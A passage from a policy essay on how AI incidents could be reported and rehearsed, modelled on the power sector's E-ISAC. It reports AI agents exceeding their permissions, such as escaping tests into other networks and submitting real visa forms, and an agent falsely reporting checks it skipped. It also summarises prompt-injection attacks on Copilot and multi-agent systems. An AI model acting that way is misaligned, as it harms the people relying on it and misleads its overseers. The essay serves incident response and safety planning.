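| An agent escapes a test and enters another company's network | Probably, as "model autonomy" | Probably | Only the software flaw it used | Yes |
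| An update makes agents skip steps | Unclear | Probably not | No | Unclear |

The developer might be able to tell the Forum about the skipped steps, because the agreement covers weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality". But the Forum's stated focus is major risks to national security and public safety, and its examples of weaknesses all involve someone trying to defeat a safeguard. Even if the developer reported the fault, the information would go through the Forum to five competitors whose models don't have the fault, but not to the bank, the hospital or the power company.

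CISA's playbook covers incidents that threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". An escaped agent could cause such an incident without a human attacker, but an agent that does authorized work badly probably couldn't.

SAFE comes closest to filling the gap. It would take reports of "agent misbehavior and operational near misses" (SiliconANGLE (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*), whether or not anyone intended harm. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said ordinary security channels are a poor fit for such cases because, when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports,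 because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. The Forum also thinks near misses belong in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty to report them could discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

But the events that SAFE members would have to report still involve unauthorized access, exposed secrets or unwanted probing. None of these happened when the hospital's agent missed the allergy. The drafters could cover such cases by adding a category for serious malfunctions that might affect other users of the same model. They would have to define it narrowly, or SAFE would receive reports of minor errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong.

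Independent researchers may soon have a broader way to report flaws. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes FLARE-AI, which lets them report flaws such as biased outputs and privacy leaks as well as jailbreaks. Its creators had built a working demonstration. FLARE-AI could help an outsider who has found a flaw reach someone able to fix it. It is less suited to the skipped steps, because the three deployers' own staff are best placed to notice them, and each deployer has seen only a few mistakes.

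The gap is partly historical. ISACs grew out of a policy on attacks against infrastructure, and the 2015 Act protects the sharing of information about cyber threats. Embarrassment probably matters too. A company that reports an attack can present itself as a victim and expect some sympathy from competitors that face the same hackers, but a developer that reports a bad update is admitting that its own product failed, and customers may use the details to sue.

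## What candid incident reporting would require among AI companies

Reports to an AI incident center would have to contain more than a typical report to the E-ISAC. A utility can help other utilities just by sharing an attacker's internet address. A hospital whose AI agent has begun to skip steps has no similarly simple clue to share, and much of what other companies would need to know is private, commercially valuable or useful to attackers.

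### What a useful report contains

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out what investigators need to explain why an agent failed. They look for causes in how developers built the system, the circumstances of the task and how the agent handled it. In the hospital's case, the developer's update may have changed how the model deals with long tasks, one patient's record may have been unusually long, and the agent then missed the allergy. A hospital that noticed only the missed allergy might add a reminder to the agent's instructions and think it had solved the problem.

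The table applies their recommendations to this invented case. It adds a row for signs that other companies can check for, the equivalent of the technical traces the E-ISAC requests after a cyber incident.

| What the report needs | The hospital's example | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, and the date it changed | The developer, and usually the hospital |
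| Instructions and surrounding software | The agent's standing instructions and the code that feeds it patient records | The hospital or its software supplier |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can read records and draft prescriptions | The hospital |
| Activity log | The agent never opened the allergy list but reported that it had checked it | The hospital, and the developer for a limited time |
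| Trigger | The fault appears in tasks of more than about 40 steps | Nobody, until someone compares several cases |
| Signs to check for | The agent's summary mentions an allergy check, but the records system shows no request for the list | Whoever works out the fault |

A utility can usually describe a break-in on its own network without outside help, but a hospital reporting a failure in an AI model needs the developer, which knows what it changed in the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a log of changes to each version's training data, training methods and surrounding code. Even with such a log, the developer may not know which change caused a failure. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. An AI center should therefore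 accept reports before anyone has explained the failure, as the E-ISAC does.

Reports of attacks on AI agents need extra details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what those details should be. It proposes recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, how much it could do without approval, and which other agents it interacted with. Memory records matter because an attacker can plant a false instruction in memory long before the agent acts on it.

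Public accounts of an AI incident can leave out details that other companies may need to protect their own systems. Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described what had happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Another company might need a different defense in each case. To find out which had happened, investigators would want the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

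This evidence can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged for the developer to store nothing. Under the EU AI Act, companies are to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this could be too short to catch an attack set up gradually. An AI center would need to be able to ask members to preserve their logs as soon as it received the first report of a problem.

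### What the details would give away

The hospital's activity log contains patients' names and illnesses. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the report and keeping the full one for investigators who need it. This would often work, but the entry that confused the agent might also be the one that identifies the patient. The hospital could instead write and share a fictional patient record that causes the same failure. It would have to write the record while the faulty version of the model was still available, which might be for only a few days.

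Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI companies than for utilities. A description of Pine River's firewall would help an attacker, but a neighboring utility couldn't use it to win customers. A developer's change log could show a rival how it trains its models, and a deployer's instructions and code may be most of what it sells. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or through restricted access. An AI center could do this if it had the expertise. Rival developers would also want to hire its analysts, so it would need rules about where they could work next.

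Warnings about attacks can also help attackers. The E-ISAC can tell 1,900 organisations about a malicious internet address without helping anyone attack a utility. But if a warning about an AI agent contains the text that makes the agent hand over data, any recipient could use that text in an attack. An AI center could send the full text to the developer first and tell deployers only which of the agent's permissions to switch off until the developer had fixed the model. That would protect a bank whose agent can function without the permission, but a bank whose agent needs it would have to either accept the risk or interrupt the agent's work.

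The collected reports would be a target for attackers because they would contain working attacks. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised concerns about both leaks of sensitive data and attacks on the reporting system. A company that used an AI agent to read incoming reports would also have to make sure the agent didn't follow any malicious instructions quoted in them.

The skipped steps are easier to share because no attacker can exploit the warning sign.

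### Who receives reports and who can punish

NERC had to keep reports from only one set of enforcement staff, but AI developers face several enforcers on two continents. The table compares the main reporting laws.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives reports | Who can penalise the company | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
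| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
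| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | National authorities, or the AI Office in some cases | Largely the same authorities | Up to 15 days, and less for the gravest incidents | Reporting article in force since August 2026, but most requirements for these systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

California and New York have different offices receive incident reports and enforce the rules, but the separation is weaker than the E-ISAC's. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, yet it lets the Office of Emergency Services pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. New York's attorney general can sue over missing or false reports, which would be hard without access to the reports. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office both receives reports about the largest models and helps the Commission enforce the rules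 on those models.

None of this is unreasonable for mandatory reports, which the E-ISAC's Code doesn't protect either. But these laws offer no protected way to report the many incidents they don't cover. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the European rules don't require an independent investigation.

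FERC found the same weakness in the original version of CIP-008. When CISA was writing its own rules, NERC passed on a more concrete list from the E-ISAC. One item was any attempt, "deliberate or inadvertent", to disrupt critical network operations for more than five minutes. That wording would suit AI because it depends on what happened, not on anyone's intentions. A similar rule for AI agents could cover cases where an agent reports completing a safety check but its logs show it never ran the check, if this happens at two or more customers.

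California could clarify some of this as it puts SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the state's choices will have consequences across the United States and abroad. Other governments might therefore copy a narrow reading of the law.

The hospital currently has no duty to report under any of these laws. If its agent counts as high-risk, EU rules will eventually require the hospital, as the deployer, to tell the supplier and the authorities about serious incidents. The deadlines are also too long for a warning, since by the fifteenth day hospitals would have been using the faulty update for two weeks. A protected channel could be much faster, because a company could send a rough account without first deciding whether the law required one.

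### A federal order without a statute

In October 2026, Anthropic told the US government that its models had misused government and other systems during testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police also said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

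The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by telling every AI company to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its leaders called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and told Anthropic to be transparent with the public, but they named no penalty for failing to disclose incidents.

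Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. NERC has such authority under the Federal Power Act. This gives utilities reason to fear enforcement, but it also makes the separation between incident reporting and enforcement meaningful, because a utility knows which powers NERC has and which staff may not use the utility's reports.

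AI companies can't be nearly as sure what they are risking. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary designing the reporting system, helps lead the task force. According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he is prepared to use a range of executive powers, including export controls, against companies that don't cooperate with the government. The government had already used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A promise to keep reports from "enforcement staff" would offer little protection if the person building the system could recommend export controls himself.

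*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Companies can hold back early warnings more easily than any other reports, since often nobody else knows about the problem. The task force will probably get them only if it clearly tells companies who can read them and what those people can do.

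### What the Federal Trade Commission's demands show

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, tested the limits of separation that same month. On 14 October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said that people at other AI companies, which it did not name, had received such demands too (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and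 changes in the design of its models.

Anthropic's disclosure did not start the investigation, which the FTC had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Five days after the task force told companies they must report their incidents, the FTC was demanding incident documents from two of them. A lawyer at another developer could easily conclude that anything reported to the task force would also reach the FTC.

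Suppose an AI center with a Code of Conduct as strict as the E-ISAC's had existed, and a developer had told it about the skipped steps. The Code would have barred the center's staff from telling the FTC, but the FTC could still have asked the developer for every document about the incident, including its copy of the report. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations, so it might have sent one to the center, which could hardly have promised to defy a valid demand.

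States can also take action against AI companies, and one organisation's internal rule can't bind them or the FTC. Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June over the safety of its users (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), and a group of state attorneys general sued the company on the day the FTC sent its demands.

Only a law could protect voluntary incident reports from regulators and private litigants. Congress could bar both from obtaining a report, or from using it as evidence, while still letting them demand the logs it was based on. Investigators would lose the developer's own explanation of its mistake, which may be the most damaging document in the file. But without protection, the developer's lawyers might advise it never to write that explanation down, and then investigators still wouldn't have it and other companies couldn't learn from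 it.

### Antitrust and the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives some information sharing legal protection, including from antitrust claims. It applies to information about a "cybersecurity threat", which it defines roughly as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm an information system or the data in it. This definition fits some AI incidents much better than others.

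The Act clearly covers hidden instructions that make an agent leak data. It probably also covers an agent that escapes from a test and enters another company's network, since the definition doesn't require a human attacker. Jailbreaks are less certain, because the Act excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, and a person who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice may not have harmed any information system. The Act almost certainly doesn't cover the skipped steps, because the agent was authorised to do the work and did it badly. A developer that told its rivals about this fault would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

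Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to incident sharing than companies sometimes fear. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should apply to a technical description of a fault in an AI system. The legal risk grows when competitors agree on what they will sell. Six developers could tell each other that a new feature is unsafe, but if they also agreed to delay it for three months, a customer or a smaller competitor might accuse them of restricting supply, even if the delay was wise.

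The 2015 Act also doesn't permit competitors to exchange customer lists or information about their future competitive plans. An AI center might want both. It would need to know which deployers use a faulty model, and a report about a dangerous new ability may reveal an unannounced product. The center could deal with this by collecting the information from each developer separately and never showing it to another developer. Its analysts would then have to judge how much they could include in a warning without revealing the product.

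Antitrust protection would not prevent lawsuits over the failure itself. If a developer told the center about the skipped steps on 1 March but didn't warn hospitals until 20 March, a patient harmed on 10 March could use the report to prove that the developer knew. This risk is a good reason to warn customers at the same time as the center, but it could also lead a nervous developer to tell neither until it is certain, which could take weeks.

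Congress could extend the 2015 Act to serious malfunctions that are likely to affect other users of the same model. It would have to word the extension carefully, or companies might claim protection for every complaint about their products.

Companies also need somewhere to discuss these problems privately with officials. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council provided this from 2006 until the Department of Homeland Security abolished it in 2025. CISA has been developing a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's Nick Andersen said the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to infrastructure operators that had no clear place in the old one. A working group on AI could usefully bring together a developer, a bank and a hospital. But meeting in private doesn't protect the documents companies bring from a subpoena,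 so the new framework would complement an incident center rather than replace it.

### Rivals instead of neighbours

Most utilities don't compete for the same households. If Pine River admits to a neighbouring utility that it forgot to install a security fix, its customers can't switch to the neighbour. A bank can switch AI developers, and a developer's sales staff would use a rival's failures to win the bank's business. Developers therefore lose more by being candid than utilities do.

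Anonymity protects AI developers less than it protects utilities. The E-ISAC can write that "a utility in the Midwest" suffered a break-in, and hundreds of companies would fit. Only a handful of developers make the most capable models. If an AI center warned that an agent had escaped from a test and entered the systems of a company that hosts models, everyone in the industry would know which developer it meant. An AI center might do better to accept that developers will recognise each other and focus on restricting how they use the information.

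Developers' shared interest in preventing accidents could offset some of this. The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's accidents with a demand on all AI companies, so each developer has a reason to help its rivals avoid another accident. This tie is weaker than the physical connection between utilities, but stronger than what ordinary competitors have.

Paying for a center should be easier. Unlike utilities, developers can't count on passing the cost on to customers, but the largest could easily afford a budget the size of the E-ISAC's. A fee would matter to a small hospital that uses AI, so the center should let deployers join for free. However, NERC can make companies pay its charges. An AI center without that legal power would depend on developers' goodwill, and a large developer that disliked one of the center's warnings could threaten to stop paying.

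Membership is the hardest part to copy. NERC keeps a registry of the companies its standards cover, sorted by what they do on the grid, such as owning power plants or operating transmission lines. These companies are easy to identify because their equipment is hard to hide. Nobody has a list of AI deployers, because a company can become one in an afternoon by opening an account. Some may not know they are deployers, because the model is inside software they bought from another company.

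The center could reach many deployers through developers and cloud providers, which know who their direct customers are. A developer could forward a warning to every customer using the affected version. But this wouldn't reach people running a downloaded open model on their own computers, and it would give a developer control over news of its own mistakes. The center would therefore also need to warn deployers through the existing ISACs for health, finance and other industries. Those ISACs could also pass their members' reports to the center, so a hospital wouldn't have to join another organisation.

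The voluntary agreements that AI companies have signed don't solve these problems. In the autumn of 2026, some of the leading developers and the White House released a joint commitment on the most advanced models. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw it as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thought it left other questions about governing these models unanswered. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but that does little to settle whether a company's incident report could end up in court.

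### Whether confidential reports would hide too much

Protecting reports could also protect companies that deserve to be exposed. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though some governments already required reports. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its limits. A confidential center might make this worse, because a developer could disclose an accident only to its competitors and still claim to be acting responsibly.

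The false homicide tip shows why this objection is serious. Detectives need to know that a tip came from a malfunctioning model, even if the developer would rather discuss it privately with other engineers. Confidentiality also hurts research. Ezell and colleagues argue that when incident data stay inside companies, outsiders can't check the analysis or hold developers accountable, and that companies have little incentive to share some of what they find.

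Supporters of a protected channel can answer that it doesn't have to replace public duties. Voluntary reports to the E-ISAC supplement mandatory ones, and an AI center could adopt the same arrangement and require members to notify anyone their systems had harmed. The mandatory report could state what happened, when, and who was affected, while the voluntary one could include details a company would be reluctant to put in an official filing, such as that an engineer had switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline.

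Authorities could also share information with the center without receiving any from it. NERC asked CISA to share the mandatory reports it would receive, and its analysis of them, with the ISACs. California's Office of Emergency Services could do the same for an AI center, which would then see the serious incidents as well as those companies volunteered. The center could regularly publish figures on the types of failure and how long companies took to fix them, similar to the trend reports that Ezell and colleagues suggest.

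This answer works only if the mandatory rules cover the incidents that the public most needs to know about, and at present they don't. If a breach of another company's systems is too minor for SB 53, companies would report most AI accidents only to the confidential center or not at all, and the critics would be right. Legislators could fix this by requiring short reports of any serious unauthorised access, whether or not anyone was hurt, and of dangerous malfunctions that affect several customers. They should also decide in advance which voluntary reports will stay protected if they widen the rules later. Otherwise, companies will write every report assuming that a regulator may eventually read it.

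## How an ecosystem-wide AI failure could be rehearsed

A warning about a faulty AI model is useful only if the companies that receive it can act on it. Exercises could help them find out whether they can before a real failure. For example, a hospital told that its agents are skipping steps might discover that nobody knows how to stop them without also shutting down the pharmacy's ordering system.

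Planners first need to decide which failures to simulate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that are safe on their own can still fail as a group. They may fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals, or collude in ways that people don't want. AI systems can also fail together simply because they depend on the same supplier.

### A provider that many companies depend on

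Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. By its own account, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software used to spot automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software crashed on machines around the world. Many people lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude, so a company that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

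Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic, partly because its engineers initially suspected an attack. The system generated a new file every few minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the service kept recovering and failing.

A faulty update can be harder to recognise than an outage because the model keeps answering. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. The first appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of that model's requests. Anthropic began to fix this bug on 4 September, a month after it appeared. In its published review, the company said the three bugs produced a confusing mix of symptoms, its tests missed the decline,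 and its privacy rules made users' complaints harder to investigate.

### A compromised connector

A connector is software that lets an agent use another program, such as an e-mail account or a customer database. It often stores tokens, which give access to a company's data without a password. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, so they may have been planning further break-ins.

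Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce responded by cancelling all the tokens, which also cut off customers who were using Drift legitimately. An exercise could test whether deployers know what would stop working if a supplier cancelled their tokens.

A connector can also become malicious through an update. One unofficial package let agents send e-mail through a service called Postmark. In September 2025, the security firm Koi found that the package had begun secretly copying the messages to an outside address. Earlier versions had been harmless, so a company that checked the package only at installation could have missed the change.

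### Instructions that spread between agents

Agents read text from one another, and that text can contain harmful instructions. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested systems in which one agent plans a task and delegates parts of it to others. In one type of attack, an agent reads a malicious web page and reports its contents to the planner. The planner treats the attacker's text as a sensible next step and tells another agent to run the attacker's code. When the agents used GPT-4o, web attacks succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the planning software. The attacks could work even if the individual agents refused to perform harmful actions, so a company that tested each agent separately might miss the weakness.

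Those agents all worked for the same user. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents that ran the same model and chatted in random pairs. A doctored image planted in one agent's memory made agents behave harmfully and spread to the agents they talked to, so the number affected grew exponentially. If the number doubled every round, it would pass a million after 20 rounds. Real attacks should spread more slowly, because different companies' agents use a variety of models and don't usually chat at random. Still, people may have only minutes to cut the links between agents, and they are unlikely to manage it without practice.

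### Many agents reacting alike

Agents can also cause trouble without a fault or an attacker if they all respond to a signal in the same way. Hammond and colleagues discuss the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply within minutes, before they mostly recovered. Something similar could happen to a bank if it were falsely reported to be about to fail. Thousands of agents, each acting sensibly for its own customer, might move their customers' money before anyone had checked the story.

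Using models from several developers reduces this risk less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A bank's backup model may therefore make the same mistake as the model it replaces.

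### What governments and companies have rehearsed

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. CyberScoop (2024) listed OpenAI, IBM, Palantir and Cisco among the participating companies, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and other US agencies. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time. The main lesson was about whom to contact in an AI incident.

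In CISA's second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations tested a draft of CISA's reporting playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers the first exercise's scenario for others to use, but not the second's. The agency doesn't seem to have published how quickly participants responded, so outsiders can't judge whether the playbook improved their performance.

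The financial industry's ISAC (FS-ISAC) held a half-day exercise in October 2024 for members' staff who worked on AI, liquidity and brand reputation. In the scenario, someone used deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine confidence in financial firms, which could cause runs on them (FS-ISAC, 2024). This is close to the case of many agents reacting alike, although it involves an attacker.

Several later exercises put officials in charge of a simulated national crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing a crisis that involved AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten American exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated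 virus led to a pandemic. In July 2026, US lawmakers played a war game about a crisis over Taiwan that included simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

A simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, dealt more directly with an AI system going wrong. In *Responding to the Unknown*, players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference. The ambiguity is worth copying because people in a real incident might not know at first whether they faced an accident or an attack.

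Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (October 2026) relayed an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them after a disaster. The leaders thought the disaster would most likely be a cyberattack that disrupted services such as banking or the internet. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) likened the sessions to Pentagon war games. Preparing for public anger is reasonable, but customers would benefit more if the companies also practised the first few hours of the disaster with the banks.

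None of these exercises appears to have measured whether companies that use AI could stop their agents or replace a faulty model. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out a similar gap in research, where there is extensive work on preventing a loss of control over AI but very little on what to do afterwards. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also see a need for comprehensive emergency protocols.

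Exercises should include accidents as well as attacks. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, helped to analyse 169 AI incidents made public between 1988 and 2021. Its slides (In-Q-Tel, 2026) show that 95 per cent involved no attacker. The share is probably lower now that criminals and governments have more reason to attack AI systems, and successful attackers may have kept some incidents out of the news. Even so, a programme that rehearsed only cyberattacks would leave out many AI incidents.

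### The US and Chinese incident channel

If an AI agent enters another country's computers, that country's government may need to learn quickly that it isn't under attack. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

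Shortly before the summit, American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for such incidents. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

The governments have settled few of the details in public. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the proposal covered AI incidents that threatened national security. But after the announcement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 11 November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation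 and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported remarks in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries would create. Six days later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The two presidents then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government appears to have announced a test of the channel or sent a real alert through it.

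The usual precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. They exchange short, formatted messages at any hour, mostly about arms control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees value in copying them because officials would have to work out procedures in advance. The important limitation she identifies is that governments know when they have moved their own missiles, but private companies run the most advanced AI models, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them.

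One of OpenAI's models, for example, entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the American official on duty could have warned Beijing only after hearing from OpenAI. A useful test of the channel should therefore start with an engineer at an AI company and measure how long a message takes to reach the right person in the other capital.

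The first tests could be much simpler, such as a daily dummy message that the other side has to acknowledge. Later, each government could send a fictional incident report and ask the other what it understood. Every message would need to be clearly labeled as an exercise, since mistaking a test for a real report could cause the misunderstanding that the channel is meant to prevent.

### An illustrative exercise

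This example exercise, with fictional companies and events, follows the GridEx pattern. An AI developer releases an update that makes agents skip steps in long tasks. A week later, attackers compromise a connector that many of the companies using those agents also use to read documents. The two problems overlap, so players who find one cause may wrongly think they have explained everything.

| Move | Developer | Cloud host | Bank | Hospital |
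|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Early signs | Three customers complain that agents report unfinished work as complete | Long tasks are ending slightly sooner than usual | A payment went through without a fraud check | A pharmacist catches a prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to |
| 1. The fault spreads | Forty more complaints arrive, but the model passes its standard tests | Customers ask whether the host has changed anything | An audit finds 60 more unchecked payments | A second patient has an allergic reaction |
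| 2. The connector attack | Withdrawing the update stops only some of the strange behavior | The connector is sending documents to an unknown address | An agent changes a supplier's account number after reading an invoice | An insurer's agent obeys an instruction hidden in the hospital's paperwork |
| 3. Everyone reacts | Customers demand a safe version within an hour | Demand for a rival's model exceeds the available computing power | A false report of insolvency makes customers' agents withdraw deposits | The backup model can't read the hospital's allergy records |
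| 4. A week later | Some logs will be deleted tomorrow | Customers ask who gets computing power first | Staff have 90,000 payments to recheck | Managers must decide which agents to restart |

The hospital's planner would choose a real ward and write the pharmacist's message in the form staff normally use. The central planners would set only the facts common to all participants, such as which version of the model is faulty and when the connector changed. They would not tell the players the causes, so the players would have to compare what they had seen to work them out.

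In Move 1, the developer has to decide whether to warn customers before it can reproduce the fault. An early warning might make hospitals switch off working agents, but waiting leaves more patients at risk. Move 2 tests whether players will revise their first explanation. By Move 3, the companies' attempts to protect themselves are adding to the problem because they all want the same backup at once.

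Executives and officials would meet on a separate day to discuss a different scenario. Suppose a popular model has developed a dangerous fault, and withdrawing it would stop emergency call centers in several states. The developer's chief executive wants to withdraw it immediately, while a governor asks for six more hours. Another developer has some spare computing power, which both a bank and a hospital group want. Then an escaped AI agent turns up in a Chinese power company's network.

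The players would have to decide who can order the withdrawal, who gets the spare capacity and who tells the Chinese government. Lawyers should be players too, because their advice could delay a warning by hours. The organisers should also make the executives phone the people they say they would call.

### What to measure

An AI exercise could produce better evidence than GridEx does if the organisers decided beforehand when each clock starts and stops.

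| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to recognise a common cause | From the first inject that shows the fault at a second company until a player correctly links the cases in writing |
| Time to warn others | From that moment until half the affected deployers have a warning that identifies the version or connector and suggests an action |
| Share able to switch models | Deployers that move a chosen task to another model within four hours and pass a set of test cases, divided by all deployers playing |
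| Share able to stop agents | Deployers whose logs show that every affected agent stopped within 30 minutes, divided by all deployers playing |

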